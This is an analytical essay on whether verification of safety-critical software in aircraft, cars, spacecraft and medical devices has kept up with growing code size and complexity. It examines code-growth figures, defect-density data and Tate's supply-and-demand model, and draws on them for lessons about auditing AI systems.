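# Does verification keep up with complexity in safety-critical software, and what does the record suggest for auditing AI?

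## What it means for verification to keep up

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, works the brakes in cars and meters drugs into hospital patients. Engineers have had to check such software for more than half a century, while the programs grew from thousands of lines of code to millions. It is hard to say whether the checking kept up, because few people have measured it. The answer now matters for AI too, because governments and AI companies want audits of AI systems. In an audit, the developer or an outsider examines whether claims about a system's safety are true. There is a long record of people attempting something similar with aircraft, cars and medical devices.

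### The terms

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, through review, testing, analysis or proof. Validation checks that the requirements themselves describe a system that is safe and does what its users need. If the requirements for a drug pump allow ten times the safe dose, software that enforces that limit passes verification, and only validation can catch the mistake. The FDA makes this distinction for medical devices in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), though it acknowledges that many textbooks use the two words interchangeably. (It has since replaced the section on manufacturing and quality-system software, but not the definitions.) The FDA also acknowledges that "it is hard to know how much evidence is enough", since no developer can test forever.

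Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance, based on evidence, that a product meets the applicable rules. The regulator does not normally repeat the verification. In US aviation, the developer plans and does the verification and keeps the records, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask to see any of them.

Each industry has its own standard for what the developer must do, and each standard requires more where a failure would do more harm. The standard for avionics, the electronics and software aboard an aircraft, is DO-178C, a 2011 document that lists objectives for planning, developing and verifying software, along with the evidence that a developer has met them. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. Carmakers use ISO 26262, whose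 software part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), runs from safety requirements to testing the finished code. It covers hazards from malfunctions, but not how well a system performs when nothing has malfunctioned. The standard for medical devices is IEC 62304, first issued as IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), which covers developing and maintaining the software, but not validation or final release of the device.

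These documents change slowly. The medical standard has had one substantial amendment, in 2015. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, reported that the committee had just worked through almost 1,500 comments on a draft second edition and might not publish it until 2029.

Software is hard to check because of its complexity, which is different from its size. Size is easy to count, usually in source lines of code (SLOC). In a study of its spacecraft software, NASA (2009) defined complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify, and warned against judging it by line count, since a short component can be very complex and a long one simple. Much of the difficulty comes from how parts interact. On some spacecraft, the antenna cannot point at Earth while the camera points at its target, and the heaters have to be off while the thrusters fire. Each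 rule is easy to state, but an engineer who changes one part has to keep all of them in mind. Complexity in this sense also depends on who is trying to understand the system. A design that seems obvious to someone trained in control theory can baffle a colleague without that training, so better training can make a system easier to check without any change to the code.

A residual defect is one still in the product after all planned checking is finished. Nobody has a list of these, so engineers can only estimate how many there are.

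Verification capacity is the amount of checking that the available people and tools can do in a given time at a given standard. The standard has to stay fixed because any team can get through more code by checking it less carefully. For verification to keep up, capacity has to grow at least as fast as the work that growing complexity creates.

Sheard, Konrad and colleagues (2017), in *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance*, tried to quantify both sides of that comparison for the FAA. They measured complexity by counting the ways an error in one component can spread to another, reasoning that certifiers need a separate argument that each one ends safely. For each exit from each component in each operating mode, an analyst multiplies the number of kinds of failure that can get out by the number of other components they can reach, then adds up the products.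 Two designs for an aircraft wheel brake scored 30 and 34.

They estimated review capacity from the Boeing 787, on which FAA staff had spent 200,000 hours over eight years, equal to 12.5 people working full time. If half of that effort went to avionics, the capacity was 50 staff-years. They estimated that review takes between 2.4 and 7.8 staff-years per thousand error paths, so 50 staff-years would cover between 6,400 and 21,000 paths. A system with more than 21,000 paths would count as too complex to assure.

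The threshold deserves little weight. The faster review speed came from one team member timing two readings of each of two short safety cases, and the slower one came from a rule of thumb about code inspection. The team calls such numbers speculative and says that no earlier research existed to supply better ones. Still, the exercise shows that a proper measurement would need a count of the arguments that need checking and a reliable estimate of how fast people check them.

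### How a shortfall would show

If verification work outgrows the capacity to do it, the most visible result would be more failures in service. FDA staff reviewed 3,140 medical device recalls from between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7%, to software. In 192 of those cases, a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect, which suggests that checking was weakest on updates. But a share of recalls in one period cannot show a trend. Failures can also appear long after release, because software takes different paths depending on its inputs, and a defect on a rarely used path can go unnoticed for years.

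If a regulator refuses to lower its standards when verification falls behind, projects will cost more and take longer instead. Defence projects are useful for checking this because they are large and their schedules are recorded. David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Defense Department, found in *Software Development May Drive Future Acquisition Cycle Times* that development times for American weapon systems had not generally increased over thirty years. The exceptions were mostly the most expensive and complex systems.

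Teams can also do less checking while the paperwork looks much the same. NASA's engineers described spacecraft whose designers had given too little thought to testing. Many tests took only a few minutes, but before each one the testers had to simulate a launch and everything after it to reach the right starting state, which could take three hours. As a result, they ran far fewer tests and left more failures to turn up in flight. The same study found that managers under cost and schedule pressure cut back on activities other than producing code.

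The last possibility is that engineers build less. This is the hardest to see, because a function nobody built leaves no accident report or overrun. Developers of the Cassini probe to Saturn dropped a feature from its command sequencer, and restored it only after an operations engineer showed that some scientific observations would be impossible without it. More often, a project drops a feature or leaves a defect unfixed because the operators have a way around it. This gives the software team less to check, but NASA found that a mission can accumulate hundreds of these workarounds, which the operators then have to remember.

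All this makes a low accident rate weak evidence that checking has kept up. The rate can stay low because checking is good, because regulators have let projects become slower and more expensive as checking got harder, or because cautious engineers have left out whatever they could not verify. It can also stay low for a while after checking has slipped. Sheard and colleagues assumed that systems flying today are safe and therefore not too complex to assure. That is reasonable for calibrating a scale, but it assumes what is in question here.

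People who study certification are less sure what the good record proves. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) considered the evidence that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, is effective, and treated its effectiveness as still needing explanation. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) was harsher about software certification across industries, describing its record as mixed, with some schemes largely ineffective and some counterproductive.

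The other signs are ambiguous too. Costs rise for many reasons, and a project may drop a feature because nobody wanted it. The case that verification has fallen behind is much stronger when several signs appear together.

### A model of supply and demand

Tate (2017) made the clearest attempt to work out whether capacity is falling behind demand. In *Software Productivity Trends and Issues*, he asked whether American defence contractors could write and maintain all the software that the Defense Department wanted. In his baseline, demand for new code grows by 15% a year, the low end of the estimates he could find, while the workforce of developers with security clearances grows by 5% and the output of each developer by 4%.

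Capacity is workforce multiplied by productivity, so it grows by a factor of 1.05 × 1.04 = 1.092, or 9.2% a year. Demand grows by 15% a year. The ratio of demand to capacity therefore grows by a factor of 1.15 / 1.092, or about 5.3% a year, and doubles in a little over 13 years.

The doubling time is very sensitive to the gap of six percentage points. If productivity grew by 8% instead of 4%, supply would grow by 13.4% a year and the ratio would take about 50 years to double. The table repeats this calculation with other assumptions, changing one input at a time.

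| Assumption | Growth in supply | Time for demand/supply to double |
|---|---|---|
| Tate's baseline | 9.2% | 13 years |
| Productivity grows 8% | 13.4% | 50 years |
| Workforce grows 10% | 14.4% | 130 years |
| Workforce grows 4% | 8.2% | 11 years |
| Productivity does not grow | 5.0% | 8 years |
| Demand grows 20% | 9.2% | 7 years |

To hold the ratio steady with everything else at baseline, productivity would have to grow by about 9.5% a year.

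These rates show how fast a gap widens. To find when it opens, Tate also needed starting levels, which he took mostly from a 2006 study of the industry. In that year 68,000 cleared developers could produce 75 million lines of code. The Department wanted 35 million new lines, plus maintenance on an installed base of 125 million. Tate assumed maintaining code would take a fifth of the effort of writing it, so maintenance added the equivalent of another 25 million lines. Total demand was therefore 60 million lines, against a capacity of 75 million. Under his assumptions, demand catches up with capacity by about 2009. By 2020 the work would need 290,000 developers, but the projected workforce is 135,000.

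That is worse than the 13-year doubling alone would suggest, because each year's new code also has to be maintained, and in the early years the amount of code under maintenance grows faster than 15% a year. With 8% productivity growth, demand still overtakes capacity, but in 2020 it exceeds capacity by roughly a quarter, whereas in the baseline it is more than double capacity.

In *Supply and Demand for Defense Software*, the slides for the same work, Tate says he pieced his data together from a dozen inconsistent and out-of-date sources and could be "exactly right, or wildly wrong". He calls his installed base of 125 million lines improbably low, given that the Army alone reported 240 million in 2009. A larger base would mean more maintenance and a worse shortfall. His workforce figure is also optimistic, since official forecasts had software employment in the whole economy growing by only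 1.6% a year.

Productivity is the least certain of these. Tate's 4% rests on published estimates in function points, a unit that measures what a program does for its users instead of how long it is. But *Let's Get Serious About Productivity* (Beckett, 2013) used the same unit on more than 2,000 projects and found productivity at about half its early-1990s level. The projects came from a vendor's database, and their mix may have changed, so this finding does not refute the 4%, but it does mean that the table's zero-growth row is not merely a worst case.

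Tate also asked why nobody had noticed the shortage, if it was real. He found some of the symptoms economists look for. Senior software architects with clearances earned at least 50% more than their counterparts elsewhere, people without formal training in software engineering filled software posts, and a single job site listed more than 10,000 vacancies. But a backlog of half a million security checks could by itself produce much of that, so these symptoms indicate a tight labour market more than they confirm the model. Six years later the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Defense Department still had not fully established a workforce of software developers and acquisition professionals.

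There is a reasonable case for expecting the gap to close. Tate compares himself to Thomas Malthus, who predicted hunger in England because the population was growing faster than the food supply. Malthus's arithmetic was right, but farming became far more productive than he had imagined. Tate similarly credits better design tools with offsetting an enormous increase in the complexity of weapons hardware. Software engineers were already declaring a crisis at a NATO conference in 1968. NASA estimates that the systems they can build have since grown a thousandfold, while software has stayed a small part of total budgets.

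Tate's model needs more than new numbers to apply to verification, because it doesn't count checking separately. It counts the writing and maintenance of defence software, and includes checking only as part of each developer's output. A tool that helps programmers write faster increases supply in the model, but it also increases the amount of code that reviewers have to check. In the 8% case, Tate's developers nearly keep up with demand, but reviewers could fall further behind unless their own work speeds up by as much. In 2017 Tate thought that machines writing software dependable enough for defence were science fiction. AI systems now write large amounts of code, so the speed of writing and the speed of checking need to be measured separately.

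## How fast the software has grown

The growth estimates behind Tate's 15% a year ran as high as 25%, which implies that code doubled every three to five years. The lowest estimate came from the US Army, which maintained 5 million lines of code in 1980 and 240 million in 2009. That total covers all the Army's systems, so it would rise even if no system grew, as long as the Army added systems faster than it retired them. For someone certifying an airliner or a car, the size of each new model matters more. The published figures on model size come from few sources, and some of the most popular ones were not measurements.

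### Aircraft

The best-known claim about aircraft is from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an industry research consortium, which says the number of lines of code in both civil and military aircraft has doubled about every four years for at least five decades. AVSI has a reason to stress this growth, because it is part of the case for AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration programme (SAVI), which develops ways to catch design errors in computer models before anyone builds the aircraft.

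*AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration Program* (Ward, 2012) plots the natural logarithm of airliner code size against the year. The fitted line has a slope of 0.177, so code size grew about 19% a year and doubled every 3.9 years (ln 2 / 0.177).

Only ten data points support the line. The Airbus series starts with a navigation system of 800 lines, followed by the A310 (400,000), the A320 (800,000), and the A330 and A340 (2 million). Boeing's points are 190,000 lines for the 757 and 767, 370,000 for the 747, 470,000 for the 737 and 4 million for the 777. The Boeing sizes come from a private email, so outsiders can't check how Boeing counted. The Airbus sizes come from a June 1991 conference paper, written before either the A330 or the A340 had flown.

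The newest aircraft on the chart is the 777, which first flew in 1994, and the line after that is an extrapolation. It reaches 299 million lines of code by about 2020, though Ward caps it at 27 million because he expected anything larger to cost too much to develop.

The GAO's guide to estimating costs reports that code grew 21-fold between the first flights of the 757 and the 777, which matches Ward's figures (4 million divided by 190,000). The flights took place in 1982 and 1994, not ten years apart as the GAO says. Even over twelve years, this growth is a doubling every 2.7 years, much faster than the fitted line. These two aircraft exaggerate the trend, because the 757 had about 40% less code than the line gives for its year and the 777 had about 50% more.

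Boeing's next all-new airliner, the 787, is a good test of the line. It first flew in 2009, when the line predicts about 38 million lines of code. IEEE Spectrum's *This Car Runs on Code*, published that year, gives 6.5 million for its avionics and onboard support systems. Porsche, comparing its cars with the aircraft, gives 14 million. Neither source explains how the lines were counted, and the two figures may cover different systems. But unless both leave out most of the aircraft's code, the amount of code in Boeing's airliners stopped doubling every four years after the 777. From the 777 to the 787, the doubling time was 21 years using the lower figure and 8 years using the higher one. None of these figures covers a newer airliner.

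The military figures have similar problems. NASA's 2009 study of spacecraft software includes a comparison with fighters, which lists 1,000 lines of code for the F-4 of 1960 and 1.7 million for the F-22 of 2000. That would be a doubling every 3.7 years. But *Software-Intensive Systems*, a textbook chapter, describes the F-4 as having no digital computer or software, and elsewhere in its study NASA puts the F-22 at 2.5 million lines.

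The GAO also reports that the F-35 has 177 times as much code as the F-16, which first flew 32 years earlier. The textbook chapter gives the first F-16 model 135,000 lines, which implies about 24 million for the F-35. Yet IEEE Spectrum gives 5.7 million for the F-35's onboard systems, and International Business Times' *Ford GT has 25 computers and more lines of code* gives 8 million. The larger total most likely includes software on the ground, such as maintenance systems. The smaller figures imply 42-fold to 59-fold growth, or a doubling every five to six years.

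### Spacecraft

NASA has better data on its own spacecraft, because for many missions its engineers could count the lines of code directly, excluding comments. Mariner 6 flew to Mars in 1969 with 30 lines, and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, launched in 2005, had 545,000. NASA fitted separate trends to robotic and crewed missions, and in both the code grew about tenfold every ten years. It put much less confidence in the crewed trend, which has only three points: Apollo with 8,500 lines, the Space Shuttle with 470,000 and the International Space Station with 1.5 million.

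The growth rate of software on robotic missions depends heavily on the starting point. From Mariner 6 to the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, the first and last missions in the series, code grew tenfold every eight and a half years on average. If the series starts six years later, with the 5,000 lines of the Viking Mars mission, a tenfold increase takes almost fifteen years. The last three missions on the chart, from 2003 to 2005, all have about the same amount of code.

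Other parts of NASA saw no clear growth. At the Goddard Space Flight Center, missions between 1997 and 2009 had from 28,400 to 149,500 lines of code, with no trend. Spacecraft from the Applied Physics Laboratory between 1995 and 2007 also showed no trend, and the larger ones had around 100,000 lines. Projects at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which included rocket engine controllers and other subsystems, mostly stayed between 30,000 and 60,000 lines.

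Goddard's software stayed about the same size for a decade. This did not surprise people there, since many of their science missions were alike apart from routine changes in instruments. They expected a jump with LISA, a planned observatory of three spacecraft flying in formation, which would need twice as many control modes, sensors and actuators. NASA concluded that software grew mainly because missions became more ambitious.

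New functions can increase the work of verification more than they increase the amount of code. A new function on a spacecraft usually brings new checks for faults, and each fault can combine with others. NASA found that the cost of testing these checks usually rises faster than their number. Code for something no spacecraft has done before may therefore need much more testing than the same amount of code that resembles the last mission's.

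### Cars

The figures usually given for software in cars are 1 million lines of code in 1990 and 100 million by 2010. *GM to Software Vendors* (Hicks, 2004) reports a speech in which Tony Scott, then chief technology officer at General Motors, gave both figures, the second as a forecast. Scott worked in the division that ran the company's information systems, and he did not explain how the code in the cars was counted.

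He also gave inconsistent numbers. In the 2004 speech, he said a typical GM car had 100,000 lines of code in 1970. In another speech, which InternetNews covered in *Not Your Father's Networked Car*, he said it had 100 lines in 1970 and 100,000 in 1990. The larger figure for 1970 is hard to believe, because the first production car with a microcomputer was GM's 1977 Oldsmobile Toronado. Even in 1981, according to IEEE Spectrum, GM's engine controls ran only about 50,000 lines.

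People repeated the numbers anyway. NASA's 2009 study charts the code in a typical GM car at 1 million lines in 1990 and a projected 100 million in 2010. Scott himself seems to have known how weak such figures were. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S. Economy* (2006), he asked "what is the yardstick for software?" and said that industry had no adequate measure of software's cost or quality.

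The forecast for 2010 was wrong for at least one of GM's own cars. Marginal Revolution's *Car fact of the day* (2017) quotes a New York Times article that puts the 2010 Chevrolet Volt at about 10 million lines of code. The article also dates the 1 million figure to "twenty years ago", which would be 1997 rather than 1990.

The 100 million figure has a second origin. In 2009 Manfred Broy, a professor at the Technical University of Munich and a leading expert on car software, told IEEE Spectrum that a new premium car "probably contains close to 100 million lines" of code. Later writers often omitted that this was an estimate and that it applied only to premium cars.

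By the late 2010s the usual figure had risen to 150 million lines of code. McKinsey's *Rethinking car software and electronics architecture* reports that the software in some vehicles grew from 10 million lines in 2010 to 150 million in 2016, but gives no source. At that rate it would have doubled about every eighteen months, and the 2010 figure is a tenth of Broy's estimate for 2009. Ford has also given 150 million for its F-150 pickup. Bosch's *Did you know* starts from 10 million in 2010 too, but gives 100 million for current cars that don't drive themselves. Bosch employs about 14,000 software engineers in its car business, yet its footnotes for these figures lead to a consultancy's report and an infographic.

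The newest figures disagree even more. *How GM uses AI to improve vehicle software* (General Motors, November 2024) put a typical new car at more than 100 million lines, the level Scott had forecast for 2010. *Synopsys Bold Prediction* (De Schutter and Serughetti, 2025) gave 300 million for modern vehicles and predicted at least 600 million by 2027. The article does not describe a count, and Synopsys sells tools for developing and simulating vehicle electronics. Focus2Move's *The Software Behind Modern Vehicles* cites the data company Statista for an average of 650 million in 2025, which may well be an old forecast for that year now reported as fact.

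The closest thing to a real count of a whole car's software comes from Volvo. In 2020 its software quality expert Vard Antinyan put the total at 100 million lines across about 120 electronic control units, the small computers that run a car's functions. Volvo equips all its models from this pool, so an individual car has less. Other carmakers may struggle to produce even this kind of count. Volkswagen has estimated that it writes only a tenth of the software in its vehicles, and suppliers often deliver control units without showing the carmaker the code.

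### Comparing the rates

The table gives the doubling time for each series, calculated from its first and last points. Aircraft are dated by first flight, except the F-4 and F-22, which are dated by NASA's dates of introduction.

| Series | First point | Last point | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 757 to 777 | 190,000 (1982) | 4 million (1994) | 2.7 years |
| Boeing 777 to 787 | 4 million (1994) | 6.5–14 million (2009) | 8–21 years |
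| F-4 to F-22 | 1,000 (1960) | 1.7 million (2000) | 3.7 years |
| F-16 to F-35, onboard code | 135,000 (1974) | 5.7–8 million (2006) | 5.4–5.9 years |
| NASA robotic missions from Mariner 6 | 30 (1969) | 545,000 (2005) | 2.5 years |
| NASA robotic missions from Viking | 5,000 (1975) | 545,000 (2005) | 4.4 years |
| Typical GM car | 1 million (1990) | 100 million (2024) | 5.1 years |

The GM row is the shakiest. If Scott's other figure for 1990 is the right one, the doubling time falls to 3.4 years.

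If checking capacity grew at Tate's baseline rate of 9.2% a year, it would double in about eight years and fall behind most of these series. It would roughly keep pace with or overtake the code on Boeing's airliners after the 777, and pull well ahead of the code on Goddard's missions. Whether checking keeps up therefore depends a lot on the product and the period. This comparison also assumes that lines of code are the right measure.

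None of these series covers medical devices. Growth rates for cars or aircraft shouldn't be applied to them, because medical devices differ so much from each other. A pacemaker has to run for years on a small battery, which limits how much computing it can do, while a hospital scanner can hold a full-sized computer. A useful series would have to follow one type of device through several generations.

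### What a line count leaves out

Even a careful count depends on what the engineers include. Some NASA projects counted every physical line, some counted logical statements and some left out comments. Some included libraries and other outside code, while others counted only what their own team had written. NASA found these differences within its centres as well as between them, so the counts for two missions from the same centre might not be comparable.

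Generated code makes software sizes even harder to compare. Engineers often draw a control system as a diagram and have a tool turn it into code. If two teams have identical designs, the one that counts the tool's output can appear to have built a far larger system than the one that counts only the input. A team that trusts the tool can concentrate on checking the diagram, while a team that doesn't has to check the generated code too.

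Reused code also inflates line counts, since a car whose display runs on Linux contains millions of lines the carmaker didn't write. Some of this code has had years of use and may need less new checking. But NASA found that commercial software often includes features a mission doesn't need, which complicate testing because they can interact with the features it does need.

Entertainment software is probably what most distorts line counts for cars. A Daimler executive reportedly said that the radio and navigation system alone in the 2009 Mercedes S-Class needed more than 20 million lines of code. That is three times the figure in the same IEEE Spectrum article for the avionics and support systems of a 787, so we can learn little about which is harder to make safe from the popular claim that a car has more code than an airliner. The code that matters most for safety is much smaller. NASA engineers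 investigating unintended acceleration in Toyotas reported about 460,000 lines in a Camry's engine control module. Ford's GT sports car has 10 million lines of "mission critical" code, according to CarAdvice's *New Ford GT operating system has more lines of code*, though the figure comes from a promotional event and Ford's definition of "mission critical" isn't clear.

Still, an inspector can leave entertainment code out of the safety check only if someone has shown that it can't interfere with the brakes or the steering. Most airliners have strict barriers between the avionics and the entertainment system, but IEEE Spectrum reported that cars mix control and entertainment systems much more. Some Mercedes drivers found that a button for the navigation system moved their seats.

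AVSI's *About the SAVI Program* defends line counts as easy to get and strongly correlated with other kinds of complexity. That is plausible for successive aircraft from one manufacturer that always counts the same way. The evidence that size predicts safety is weaker. In their work for the FAA, Sheard and colleagues first measured the size of avionics systems, in lines of code and in components, and turned to counting error paths only when they could not find a clear link between size and safety.

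Interactions between software components can grow much faster than the software's size. Ten components have 45 possible pairs and twenty have 190, so doubling the number of components can roughly quadruple the number of connections. Good design avoids most of these connections by letting each component communicate with only a few others. NASA noted that a large system with a clear structure can be easier to understand than a small one made of a few huge modules that pass everything to each other.

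Another alternative to counting lines is to measure branching, most commonly with cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of decisions in a function plus one. Antinyan's figures for Volvo also include 10 million conditional statements and 3 million functions, so the average function makes roughly three decisions and scores a little over 4. Many coding guidelines set a limit of 10. By this measure most of the code is simple, although an average can hide some very complex functions.

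The connections between functions look harder to deal with. Volvo's code calls those 3 million functions from 30 million places, about ten per function, so an engineer who changes one may have to think about ten places that rely on it. An engineer who reads one function at a time would miss these connections.

Data on how such connections have grown over time would be more useful. NASA cites a 1998 industry report that found exponential growth over thirty years in both the amount of code in civil aircraft and the number of signals it has to process. This suggests that the code grew in the years up to the 777 at least partly because it had more to coordinate.

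## Defect rates and failures in service

The number of defects left in a program is its size multiplied by its defect density, which is usually given per thousand lines of code. A program of 500,000 lines with one defect per thousand lines contains 500. If the next version has twice as much code at the same density, it will contain 1,000. Developers would have to halve the density to keep the total at 500.

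Defect density therefore has to fall as fast as code grows to keep the total number of defects constant. If code doubles every four years, as AVSI says it has in aircraft, density has to fall by 16% a year (1 − 2^(−1/4) = 0.159). After twenty years it has to reach 1/32 of its starting value, for example from 1 defect per thousand lines to 0.03. On NASA's robotic spacecraft, where code grew about tenfold every ten years, density would have to fall to a hundredth of its starting value in the same time. Boeing's airliners have needed a much smaller reduction since the 777, because their code has grown more slowly.

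NASA's defect densities have fallen far more slowly than that. Shi's (2020) slides from the Goddard Space Flight Center, *Software Reliability in Space Applications*, give a density of 0.6 defects per thousand lines of code found in operation in the late 1990s. The average over 17 missions at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was 0.38, and Goddard's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, launched in 2009, had 0.46. The slides don't date the 17 missions, so the rate of decline depends on how long the drop from 0.6 to 0.38 took. Density halved about every 17 years if it took 11 years, or about every 33 years if it took 22.

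Even if defects per thousand lines fell at the faster rate, missions whose code grew tenfold in a decade would have more than six times as many defects found in operation by the end of the decade. Goddard's missions probably avoided this increase, but mostly because their code stayed about the same size. At the faster rate, it would take another 32 years to get from 0.38 defects per thousand lines to NASA's target of 0.1.

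### What counts as a defect

Published defect densities differ by a factor of several thousand, and much of the difference comes from what people count. Stroud, a researcher at the safety consultancy Adelard, gives an example in the talk *Experience with static analysis* (2026). Adelard used a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, to check part of a mature and widely used industrial control system. The tool reported 2,462 possible defects in 165,785 lines, or about 15 per thousand lines.

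Analysts then went through the reports by hand, judged 95 to be significant, merged those into 13 separate issues and ended with eight. Stroud divides the eight by a slightly smaller count of 120,499 lines and gets 0.07 per thousand, about a two-hundredth of the first figure of 15. The software looks much better or worse depending on which figure is quoted. Neither figure covers everything that might be wrong, because Adelard had set the tool to look for eight kinds of defect, and a tool like this can't detect a missing requirement.

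The best-known figures for avionics are higher still. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reports on the analysis of military aircraft software for the UK Ministry of Defence. The programs had between 3,000 and 300,000 lines and controlled systems including engines, fuel and anti-skid brakes. Those written in C averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, and the worst had 500. Programs in Ada, a language common in defence work, averaged 25. The figure for SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that makes code easier to analyse, was 4. About 1% of all anomalies had implications for safety.

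German also argued that even the most extensive testing leaves the kind of anomalies the analysts found in place, a conclusion people still repeat. DO-178B, the avionics standard of the time, graded software from level A to level E by the worst effect of a failure, and required more thorough testing at level A than at level B. The analysts found no significant difference in anomaly rates between those two levels.

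Dewi Daniels, who worked on the analysis, disagrees. He led a team at Lloyd's Register that examined the software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, in about 1996. In Daniels (2019), *Thorough Test Suite?*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, he wrote that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification when his team and a second company analysed it. The schedule was tight, so they worked during development. They also recorded everything they found, from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

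Daniels had himself analysed the program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never built safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write it. The design didn't match the requirements, and the code didn't match the design. The certification process caught the problem in this case. The engineer responsible for approving the program rejected it, and Daniels says that Lockheed eventually bought a replacement from another supplier. Martyn Thomas (2019), who had cited the analysis earlier in the same thread, replied that the article had "certainly misled me".

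The C-130J figures are not residual defect densities, and they can't show whether level A testing works. The ranking of languages is more reliable, since Daniels accepts that SPARK did better than Ada and Ada better than C. But there was only one SPARK program, and its developers had also written a formal specification and used proof tools, so the language may explain only part of its better result.

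The Space Shuttle is a better source of evidence on residual defects because its engineers kept detailed records. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes about 420,000 lines of flight code and a team of about 275 people, roughly one for every 1,500 lines. The same team also looked after 1.4 million lines of supporting software. For each fault, the team recorded which lines were involved, how long the fault had been there and why nobody had caught it earlier. Then they changed the process that had let it through and searched the rest of the code for similar faults.

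James Orr, who worked on testing this software, analyzed its most dangerous errors in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). He reports that engineers logged 2,764 errors before the first flight in 1981. When the Challenger was lost in January 1986, in an accident that software did not cause, the code still contained more than 300 errors that people found over the next 25 years. If the code was then about the size the Council gives, that is more than 0.7 errors per thousand lines. The Shuttle is known for far lower densities, below 0.1, but those figures count defects per thousand lines of modified code in later releases.

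The 300 errors were unknown in 1986, so a defect density calculated then from known defects would have been much lower. The same problem affects every figure for software still in use, because a low density can mean that few defects remain or that few people have looked for them.

| Software | What people counted | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| C-130J, worst C program (about 1996) | All anomalies, during development | 500 |
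| C-130J, average Ada program | All anomalies, mostly before full verification | 25 |
| Industrial control system (2026) | Everything the tool reported | 15 |
| C-130J, SPARK program | All anomalies | 4 |
| Space Shuttle (1986) | Errors discovered over the next 25 years | More than 0.7 |
| NASA, late 1990s | Defects found in operation | 0.6 |
| 17 JPL missions (by 2020) | Defects found in operation | 0.38 |
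| Industrial control system (2026) | Significant issues after manual review | 0.07 |

I don't think this table is evidence of a trend. The three rows for NASA and the Shuttle come closest to measuring the same thing, and they differ by less than a factor of two.

### A thousand defects in a million lines

People often repeat an estimate that a million lines of well-made flight software contain about 1,000 residual defects, of which 900 are benign, 90 are of medium severity and 9 could be fatal. It comes from NASA's 2009 study of flight software, which calls it a thought experiment. The study did not count the nine potentially fatal defects but calculated them by assuming that a good team with a very good process leaves one defect per thousand lines, and that each step up in severity has a tenth as many defects as the one below.

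The same NASA study gives other densities elsewhere. Its summary says an exceptionally good process can get down to one defect per 10,000 lines, while a diagram based on a 1992 conference paper shows two per thousand left after testing. The study therefore supports totals of 100, 1,000 and 2,000 defects for the same million lines. Gerard Holzmann, who wrote the study's appendix on residual defects, gives ranges in his slides, *Software Safety*, of 1 to 10 defects per thousand lines for a good process and 0.1 to 1 for a great one. His appendix counts only the defects that eventually show up, whereas the body of the study counts all those that remain in the code, which could be many more.

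There is slightly more evidence for the split by severity. Holzmann calls it a rule of thumb, but he says it seems to match the data from some of NASA's larger robotic missions, such as Cassini. An analysis in 1986 found that about one in 50 of the errors in the Shuttle's software for ascent and re-entry could have killed the crew. Between the Challenger accident and the next flight in 1988, engineers found five such errors in software that had already flown, and they found none in flown software after that. Five errors out of 300 is one in 60, close to the 1986 figure.

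The tenfold rule implies one in 100, which was about right for the Shuttle but somewhat optimistic. The table applies both ratios to a million lines of code.

| Residual defects per 1,000 lines | Total | Potentially fatal at 1 in 100 | Potentially fatal at 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 2 |

The uncertainty about density matters far more here than the uncertainty about severity. It is also doubtful whether anyone can sort defects by severity in advance. Holzmann writes that almost all software failures in space missions came from unexpected combinations of individually harmless events.

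His example is the loss of the Mars Global Surveyor. A routine update reached only one of the spacecraft's two computers. When operators corrected this, they wrote a value to the wrong place in memory and corrupted a setting that the spacecraft rarely needed. Months later, when the spacecraft moved its solar panels to their winter position, the bad data triggered a fault and put it into a safe mode. It then turned its panels towards the Sun, which also exposed the batteries and overheated them. The software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging. The spacecraft also needed the corrupted setting to point its antenna at Earth, so it could not report the problem. A reviewer grading these problems one at a time would probably have called all of them minor.

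With 100 defects, there are 9,900 ways for one to follow another. That number grows roughly with the square of the number of defects, just as the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of components. Almost none of these pairs will both occur and matter, but testers can't try them all to find the ones that will.

### How defects become failures

Some residual defects can go years without causing a failure because the conditions that trigger them are rare. One defect in Stroud's control system affected a timer. The processor handled 16 bits at a time, so the software had to read the 32-bit clock value in two halves. If the lower half rolled over between the two reads, the timer got a value that was wrong by more than a minute. This could happen only during a window of 100 billionths of a second, once every 65.5 seconds. Stroud calculates that a device reading the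 clock once a second will have this error about once every 20.8 years.

Hardly any test would catch that. But a plant with 60 of these devices would see the error about every four months, and if a manufacturer had 10,000 in service, the error would occur about every 18 hours. The number of failures therefore depends on the number of copies running as well as the number of defects. If a company sells twice as many devices, failures can double even though the number of residual defects stays the same.

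The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, had a timing defect too. The machine gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. Most timing defects do far less damage, either because nothing important depends on the result or because something else catches the error.

The Shuttle carried a separate backup flight system in case the primary software failed. In September 1981, the crew of the second mission was in a simulator, practising an emergency landing in Spain after the failure of all three main engines, when all four primary computers froze. The software had restarted a task before it had finished setting up, so the computers jumped to unrelated code. The crew switched to the backup, and it worked. In a real flight, the same freeze would have required the third engine to fail between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. The first Shuttle crew had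 flown with the defect in April.

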